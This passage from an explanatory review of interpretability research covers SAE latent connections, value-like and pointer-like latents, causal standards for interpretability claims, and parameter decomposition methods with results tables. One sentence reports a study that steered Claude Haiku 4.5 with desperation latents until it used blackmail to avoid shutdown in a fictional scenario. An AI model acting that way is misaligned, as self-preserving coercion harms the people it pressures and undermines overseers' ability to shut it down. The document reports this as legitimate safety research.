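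The latent with no effect feeds into later latents for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. The other feeds into latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore tried the question "What is the hex value of green?" Suppressing the first latent now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To find the important connections, the team weighted each one by the coactivation of its two latents. This should help with interference weights, since a connection between latents that are never active together has no effect in practice.

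They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
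| That text, and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| That text, and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than the list of words, but the ranking was far from perfect even with all the information. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the team presents the work as preliminary. In a more safety-relevant example, the team found several latents related to desperation and used them to steer Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one latent made the model use blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it.

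### Latents that act as functions

A latent can matter to a computation without pushing the output in any fixed direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) compares latents to values and pointers in a computer program. Value-like latents carry particular information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, while pointer-like latents support an operation, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time it appeared.

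They looked for pointer-like latents in three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. The model had to copy from random word sequences, use labels that the prompt assigned to words, apply rules about invented categories, or translate words. For each task, they kept latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90 percent of examples, and consistently across prompts. This left between 4 and 78 latents.

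They then ablated all the selected latents for a task at once, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. The controls were other latents with similar activity. The table gives the results for the Top-k SAE.

| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Assigned labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
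| Invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The effects were much weaker in the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell by 4 to 29 percentage points. So a few latents can make a large causal contribution, but how much of the operation they capture depends on the SAE. Ablating them together doesn't show that each one is necessary.

To see whether individual latents had consistent effects, Hoang and colleagues removed each latent in many contexts and recorded the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, one of their measures is the average similarity between the lists:

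$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k).$$

If removing a latent always lowers the score for "France" and changes little else, $C$ is close to 1. If the latent helps with copying, removing it might lower the score for "enlarged" in one context and "find" in another, so $C$ would be close to 0.

Few latents of any kind had a single consistent effect. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered, while those of value-like latents more often varied along a few directions. A test that requires a feature to have one consistent effect on the output would therefore reject latents that the network may compute with. These latents resemble the loop counter in Smith's critique, which we can understand only through how the program uses it.

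### What a causal claim about a feature requires

The claim that a network computes with a particular feature is causal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that researchers who make such claims should specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the alternative explanations that their evidence can't rule out.

The paper uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. Suppose we want to know how a model refuses harmful requests. If its activations predict refusal, we have found an *association*. If changing the activations makes refusals more common, we have evidence about an *intervention*. If we claim that the model would have refused a particular harmful request it answered, had an activation been different, we are making a *counterfactual* claim. Evidence for one kind of claim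 is not enough for the next. An SAE on its own provides only associations, and so does an automatic label that predicts when a latent is active.

Even the result of an intervention may be consistent with several explanations. Steering may show that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour, but the network may normally use a different one. Ablation may miss a pathway that the network does use, because another pathway may produce the same output when we remove the first. For a single prompt, we can rerun the network with one activation changed, but it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed, for example whether to let later layers adjust to the change.

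The evidence must also distinguish the proposed feature from mixtures of it with other features. To show that a network uses "car" rather than "car plus cat", we need cases where cars and cats vary separately, and a later computation that responds to one without the other. How precisely we need to identify the feature depends on our purpose. According to the paper, steering may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual units within it.

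Many interpretability papers seem to claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as overclaiming. The count depends partly on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

### Dividing the weights instead

Starting with activations may be a mistake if the aim is to find the units a network computes with, because the weights do the computing and activations are only their inputs and outputs. A transcoder replaces a layer with a different function, so however well it predicts the layer's output, we still have to work out how the original weights produce that output. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing the weights into components. These add up to the original weights, so a researcher who understands a component should be able to edit the weights and predict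 what will change.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, but it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a version that requires less computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended that version to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, and found components in GPT-2 small for concepts such as golf and basketball. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

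#### How parameter decomposition works

The method starts by writing each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^T$ is a component, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent because several may belong to one larger mechanism. A component multiplies $u_c$ by the dot product of $v_c$ and the incoming activation vector, then adds the result to the output. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

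Next, the method has to use as few components as possible on each input. A second network estimates a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. A component with an importance of 0 should be removable without affecting the output, and a penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

Training tests these estimates by removing unimportant components. It multiplies each component by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's final predictions. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible. Removing *any* combination of unimportant components should leave the predictions unchanged. If one component raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both therefore count as important, though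 they would not if the test only removed them together.

This test should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced a component for dogs with two full-strength copies, one for poodles and one for terriers. When the input is a poodle, the terrier copy would be unimportant, so the method must allow it to stay on. With both copies on, the output would be twice as strong as it should be. If each copy had half the strength instead, every dog input would require both, so splitting would not reduce the number of components needed for each input.

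Finally, each component has to be simple, because otherwise the entire network could count as a single component. The form $u_c v_c^T$ limits what a component can do, and another penalty discourages components that are important on many inputs, so that unrelated mechanisms don't end up in the same component.

#### How well it works

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices into components, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, 205 of these were important at a given token. The table shows the model's loss on new text when the remainder $\Delta$ is left out. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

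| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The components add up to nearly the original model, but the model loses much of its ability when it runs on only the few hundred that the method selects for a token. The selection also fails under a long enough search for the worst combination of components to remove. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but they acknowledge that their decomposition is not robust at that level.

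Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers. With each method's usual training, the components gave a lower loss for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training objectives, although transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. The components were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less splitting. The researchers also found components that span several attention heads, and they changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

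A commenter on the LessWrong post about this work expected the method to struggle with mechanisms that a network uses at every token, because they would always be important together.

#### Larger networks

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extend the method by tying components to activation features. The same sparse code that reconstructs the activations also switches components on and off. They train the active components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, instead of relying on the model's final predictions.

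They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) into 442,368 components. GPT-2 small seems to be the largest network that anyone had fully decomposed this way by late 2026. They also decomposed single matrices from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B.

One study compared methods by showing a language model four examples that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, then asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

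| Components | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| A transcoder, read as a parameter decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues' method scales better partly because it has fewer requirements. They tested requiring components to add up to the weights and to survive removal in any combination, but left both requirements out because they didn't reliably improve the results. However, those requirements are the main reason to think that components are parts of the network's own mechanism. Without them, a component could be interpretable without being faithful, like the object latents in the transcoder example.

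### A replacement for features or a test of them

Components can't replace features entirely, because we have to know what a component reads and writes to understand it. One reader of the Apollo essay pointed out that even if we know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Cao and colleagues explain components by the features they read and write. In one layer of GPT-2, they found a component that reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox. It passes its result to another component, which writes to features for news, papers and tabloids.

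Components can still help decide which features are real. We could count something as a feature only if a component of the weights reads or writes it. In the squaring example, this picks out (1, 2, 2), which we couldn't have found from the activations alone. It also allows features with several dimensions. Rotating the character count takes at least two components of the form $u_c v_c^T$, and if these always work together, it makes sense to treat what they read as one feature.

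But this criterion is only as good as the decomposition, and a matrix can have several. The layer that doubles colour and leaves shape alone can be written as

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle expression has one component for colour and one for shape, so each object needs both. The right-hand expression has one component for blue eggs and red cubes and another for red eggs and blue cubes, so each object needs only one. If all the inputs are eggs and cubes, requiring few components per input favours the mixtures, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. Separate colour and shape components need fewer per input on average only if more than half of the inputs have just one of the two properties.

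Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some of their decompositions, where a component took part in one computation when its reading was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. They added the penalty on frequently used components to discourage such mixtures, but it wouldn't help with the eggs and cubes, because each mixed component is needed for only half of the objects.
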